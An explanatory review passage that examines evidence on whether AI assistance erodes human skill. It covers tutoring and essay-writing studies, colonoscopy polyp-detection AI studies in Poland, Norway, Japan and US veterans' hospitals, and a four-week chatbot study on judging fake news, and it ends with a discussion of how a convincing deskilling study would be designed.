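The most important difference may be whether the assistant does the part of the work that the test later measures. GPT Base solved the same kind of problem as the exam, and Shen and Tamkin's assistant wrote the Trio code that the quiz was about. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, the test covered knowledge of the topic, while ChatGPT could also help with the essay. Students with AI spent 12% less time on writing and 10% more on reading and searching, so handing over some of the writing may have left them more time for the material on the test. They might have done less well on a test of essay drafting. When the students wrote another essay without AI a week later, those who had mostly used ChatGPT to write for them had lost their earlier gains in quality, whereas those who had used it to explain things tended to write better.

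A guided tutor leaves more of the tested work to the student. But unlike GPT Base, GPT Tutor both withheld answers and had the correct solutions, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effects of these two differences. A third chatbot that had the solutions and gave them on request would have separated them. The equations above suggest that this chatbot would have raised practice scores as much as GPT Tutor did but still left exam scores about 3.5 points below the control group's, though the exam estimate is very uncertain.

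People's goals also matter. The programmers had fixed pay and instructions to work fast, which gave them little reason to study code that already worked. Contractor and Reyes's students earned a lottery ticket for each correct test answer. Whatever tool it buys, a company that measures new employees by how many tasks they finish creates conditions closer to those in the programming experiment.

The comparison group also affects how good a tutor looks, so the same tutor could seem effective in one study and not in another. Hints from ChatGPT did much better than no help, whereas GPT Tutor did no better than a textbook and notes after a teacher's review.

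There is also some evidence against explanations based on the type of task or tool. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no significant differences by subject, type of learning task, length of use, chatbot or model version. But these categories do not separate assistants that give answers from those that give hints, the difference that seems to have mattered most in the Turkish school.

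## Longer exposure: endoscopists over months and news readers over four weeks

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues looked for deskilling in 19 endoscopists, doctors who perform colonoscopies by passing a camera through the large bowel to find and remove growths. Each had done more than 2,000. After their clinics introduced an AI system, they found growths in fewer patients when working without it than they had before. *Augmentation or erosion*, an October 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of deskilling in clinicians.

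### An AI that marks polyps

The system marks suspected polyps on the live video. It is not a generative assistant like ChatGPT. The doctor still steers the camera and decides what to remove, so a doctor who relies on the system is offloading only the task of spotting polyps.

Budzyń and colleagues measured performance with the adenoma detection rate (ADR). Adenomas are polyps that can turn into cancer.

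$$\text{ADR} = \frac{\text{colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma or cancer}}{\text{all colonoscopies}}$$

ADR is a widely accepted measure of quality because patients of doctors with a higher ADR are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. But nobody knows how many patients had an adenoma that the doctor missed, so a fall in ADR could mean that doctors are missing more adenomas or that fewer of their patients have them.

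Four Polish centres installed the AI in November and December 2021. After that, it was automatically turned on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before installation and the three months after, excluding each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after installation.

| | Before AI arrived | Afterwards, without AI | Afterwards, with AI |
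|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Adenoma detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

The fall of 6 percentage points in adenoma detection during unaided colonoscopies has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. After adjustment for differences between patients, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower (odds ratio 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). From a starting rate of 28.4%, that would mean a drop to about 21.5%, so the adjustment did not shrink the fall. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed, but they were too rare for the study to rule out a moderate drop.

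### Other reasons the rate could fall

Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study, which let the centres take more patients from the waiting list for diagnostic colonoscopies. The number in the analysis rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggests that a heavier workload left doctors rushed or tired. That is possible, but these figures cover only diagnostic colonoscopies, and since screening had stopped, the doctors' total workload may have risen much less.

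A change in the patients is harder to rule out. People who had been on the waiting list may have been less likely to have adenomas. The researchers adjusted for age, sex and whether a patient had alarm symptoms such as bleeding, but they did not know why 35% of the earlier patients and 40% of the later ones had come for a colonoscopy. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a commentary for the American College of Gastroenterology, Zhou (2025) concludes that the adjustment probably did not remove all the differences between the two groups. She also notes that the study did not record how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect what they find.

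The results with AI fit this explanation. In an earlier randomised trial, the same system raised the ADR by about a fifth. If neither the doctors nor the patients had changed, the rate with AI should have been about 34% (28.4 × 1.2), but it was 25.3%. Within the later period, the rate was 13% higher with AI than without, so the AI may have helped roughly as usual while something lowered both rates. Patients with fewer adenomas would lower both, but so could doctors who had become less attentive whether or not the AI was on.

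Zhou also questions whether the centres randomly assigned all the later patients to AI or no AI. If staff had booked higher-risk patients on AI days, the patients examined without AI would have had fewer adenomas. But this could not explain the whole fall, because the rate for all 1,382 later colonoscopies was 24.0%, below the earlier rate even though more than half of them used AI.

Much of the fall came from a few doctors. At the centre with the highest initial rate, the rate fell from 39.7% to 27.6%. Without that centre, the overall rate fell from 24.7% to 20.2%, which could be due to chance (*p* ≈ .08). The rate for the five female endoscopists fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell only from 25.2% to 22.4%. There is no obvious reason why AI would affect women more. Budzyń and colleagues mention regression to the mean as a possible cause of the larger drops. After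 an unusually good three months, a centre will tend to do worse in the next three.

### Lost skill or changed habits

Even if AI caused the fall, lack of practice is an unlikely mechanism. The doctors did 648 unaided colonoscopies in the later period, not far below the 795 they had done before. Osmani doubts that people with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead. For example, a doctor used to waiting for the AI's mark may search less actively when working without the AI.

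van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, call such a shift "skill reallocation". If the AI reliably points out polyps, doctors may spend less effort on watching for them and more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel. This is harmless while the AI works, but it becomes dangerous if the system fails or misleads. They recommend that hospitals track performance with and without AI separately and schedule regular work with the AI off.

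In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov suggested that the study may have understated the problem. The ADR leaves out sessile serrated lesions, another kind of growth that can lead to cancer, and AI systems do little to help doctors find them. In their reply, Budzyń and two co-authors agreed that deskilling might be greater for these lesions. They described their study as a way to generate hypotheses and called for trials to establish whether the effect is real.

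### Studies that found no decline

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists before they had AI, while they used it and after they lost it. Mori also worked on the Polish study. The researchers counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm. This measure needs no laboratory analysis but depends on the doctor's estimate of size.

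| Colonoscopies with a polyp of at least 5 mm | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group changed significantly between the periods before and after AI. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. That interval excludes a fall as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69 but allows a drop from 28% to about 23%. AI had not helped these doctors find more polyps, so they may have relied on it too little to lose any skill.

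The apparent improvement among the less experienced doctors is misleading. Three of the seven did no more than 25 colonoscopies each in the last period, and these three had found the fewest polyps at the start. The other four found polyps in 37.5% of colonoscopies before AI and 38.8% after. The less experienced doctors were also still learning, and the first and last periods were about 17 months apart on average, so ordinary experience could have hidden a loss caused by AI.

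Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days. Deskilling might then disappear once the AI is gone. But *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura and colleagues, 2025), a Japanese study, also tested doctors who were still using AI and found no decline. It analysed 4,712 colonoscopies from 2021 to 2023 at a centre that had installed AI in half its examination rooms. The colonoscopies were performed by 53 endoscopists, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). In rooms without AI, doctors who had started with a high ADR kept improving, while those with a low one showed no significant change. The study was not randomised, and three years of experience could again have offset some loss of skill.

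Budzyń and colleagues also suggested that deskilling may have made AI look better than it is. In many trials, the same doctors work with and without AI, so a drop in their unaided performance would make AI's benefit look larger. Dominitz, Gawron and McKee (2026) avoided this problem in *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy*, a large American study whose control group had no AI. They compared 42 randomly chosen veterans' hospitals and clinics that received AI with 97 that had to wait. The ADR rose from 50.7% to 54.9% with AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% without it. AI can therefore raise detection even when the comparison group is not deskilled, but the study does not show how the doctors with AI would have performed if they had lost it.

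### Where endoscopists look

Eye tracking offers one possible reason doctors might miss more polyps after getting used to AI. In *The influence of computer-aided polyp detection systems on reaction time*, Troya, Fitting and colleagues (2022) showed 21 people colonoscopy videos with and without AI marks. With the marks, people's eyes travelled a shorter distance over the screen. People did not spot polyps any faster with the marks, and they more often mistook normal tissue for a polyp.

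A shorter gaze path could mean that people searched less or that they searched more efficiently. Some evidence suggests that searching widely matters. *Peripheral gaze guidance improves adenoma detection rate*, in GI & Hepatology News, describes a randomised trial in which researchers steered some doctors' gaze towards the edges of the screen. Those doctors had an ADR of 53.3%, compared with 39.2% for the others. If AI marks keep the gaze near the centre, doctors could miss polyps at the edge that the AI also misses.

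However, Troya and colleagues measured gaze while the AI was on. To support the deskilling explanation, researchers would have to show that the search stays narrow after the AI is turned off. *Eye-tracking dataset of endoscopist-AI teaming during colonoscopy* points out that such studies have mostly used recorded videos, whose viewers do not have to steer a camera while they look. The dataset includes 80 segments from live procedures, which could help show whether the difference appears in real work.

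### Four weeks of judging news with a chatbot

The most comparable study of a generative assistant lasted four weeks. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) asked people in the US and UK to judge whether news items were real or fake. Each item was a headline with a picture, and the fakes were AI-generated.

Participants did three sessions, two weeks apart. In each one, they

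1. judged four items alone, two real and two fake;
2. discussed the same items with a chatbot running GPT-4o, which searched the web and tried to persuade them of the right answer, and then judged the items again;
3. judged four new items alone.

When people's first answer was wrong, they changed it after 81% of their conversations with the chatbot, and their accuracy rose by 21 percentage points on average. The researchers had removed beforehand the six items that the chatbot misjudged, so people had good reason to trust it. The study therefore measures what people learned from a reliable assistant, not whether they accepted its mistakes.

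| Accuracy without AI | Change from week 0 to week 4 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| At the start of the session | −6.8 points | −15.3 to +1.7 |
| On new items, straight after using AI | −15.3 points | about −24 to −7 |

The larger fall equals about 0.6 fewer correct answers out of four. Almost all of it came from fake items, and accuracy on real ones stayed about the same. People had not just become more inclined to call everything real, because that would have raised their accuracy on real items.

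Rani and colleagues interpret the contrast between the two rows as a sign that people became dependent or tired during each session and partly recovered before the next. But the two changes differ by only 8.5 points, and by a rough calculation from the published intervals, this gap could easily be due to chance. The results are consistent with a temporary drop like the one other researchers found within one session, a lasting loss, or a mix of the two.

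The study also had no control group, so AI may not have caused either change. By the third session, people knew the routine and may have put less effort into the last few items. The fakes could also have been harder in week 4. The analysis adjusted for differences between people but not between news items, and with only 49 items in total, a few difficult ones could have affected the results. Rani and colleagues acknowledge that they need a group without AI to find out why accuracy fell.

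Of the 105 people recruited, 28 dropped out and 10 failed attention checks. The analysis follows the same 67 people throughout, so losing the others cannot alone create a decline. But it makes the result less representative, since people who found the sessions dull or the chatbot annoying were probably more likely to leave.

The test may also have missed some of what people learned. Several participants said the chatbot had taught them to check a story against other sources, which is good advice but little help in a test where they had to judge a headline and a picture on sight.

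The researchers suggest that a chatbot that asks guiding questions would teach people more than one that argues for an answer. People whose chatbot asked more guiding questions were better at spotting fakes alone afterwards (a correlation of 0.29, *p* = .047). But they had also been better before they talked to the chatbot (a correlation of 0.46), so it may have asked more questions of people who were already right. The researchers also tested about 20 such strategies, so one result just under the 5% threshold is weak evidence.

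In a press article on the study, *AI's impact on cognitive ability*, Cramer begins by saying that the more people let AI think for them, the less capable they are without it. But everyone in the study used the same chatbot on the same schedule, so the study did not compare people who used AI more with people who used it less.

### What would show a lasting loss

A convincing study would start with an unaided test before anyone has AI, then randomly assign some people to use it and others to go without. If *A* is the unaided performance of the group with AI and *C* that of the control group, the effect of AI is

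$$\text{effect} = (A_{after} - A_{before}) - (C_{after} - C_{before})$$

Suppose the ADR in colonoscopies done without AI falls from 28% to 22% at clinics that have introduced AI, and from 28% to 24% at clinics that have not. AI would then account for 2 percentage points of the 6-point fall, and the other 4 would come from something that changed at both groups of clinics, such as the patients. The Polish study measured the fall only at clinics that had introduced AI.

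To measure deskilling, researchers would have to randomise doctors or clinics, because randomising patients still exposes every doctor to the AI. The American veterans' study did this, and it could have measured deskilling if the clinics with AI had also switched it off on randomly chosen days. *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* (GI & Hepatology News) reports that the veterans' health system has decided to buy the devices for all its facilities, so the opportunity to run such a study there is closing.

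A study also needs a recovery period, with repeated tests after the AI is gone. These invented scores show how unaided performance might develop.

| | Before AI | After six months with AI | One week after losing it | Three months after losing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control group, never had AI | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Habit of waiting for the AI | 80 | 70 | 80 | 80 |
| Skill that returns with practice | 80 | 70 | 70 | 80 |
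| Lasting loss | 80 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

The Polish researchers stopped measuring at the second column of scores, where the last three rows are identical. Frequent testing would help tell those rows apart, but each unaided test is also practice, so too many tests could prevent the decline they are meant to detect.

Such a study would need about 800 unaided colonoscopies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 28% and 22%, and about 3,400 in each group for a difference between 28% and 25%. The numbers needed in practice would be higher, because colonoscopies by the same doctor tend to have similar results.

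Research on pilots suggests that different parts of a skill should be tested separately. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and his co-authors cite a 2016 study by Haslbeck and Hoermann as evidence that automation has weakened pilots' manual flying. But a 2014 simulator study of 16 airline pilots by Casner and colleagues found that instrument scanning and hand control were mostly intact, even when the pilots rarely practised them. The pilots had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument. Those whose minds wandered more while the automation was on did worse on these tasks.

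In colonoscopy, the doctor still does all the steering by hand, so any decline would more likely appear in the search for polyps. Researchers could test the search separately by showing doctors recorded videos in which the researchers already know where every polyp is. A change in the patients could not then explain a drop in the share of polyps found. Researchers would still need to test doctors during live procedures, where they have to search and steer at the same time.
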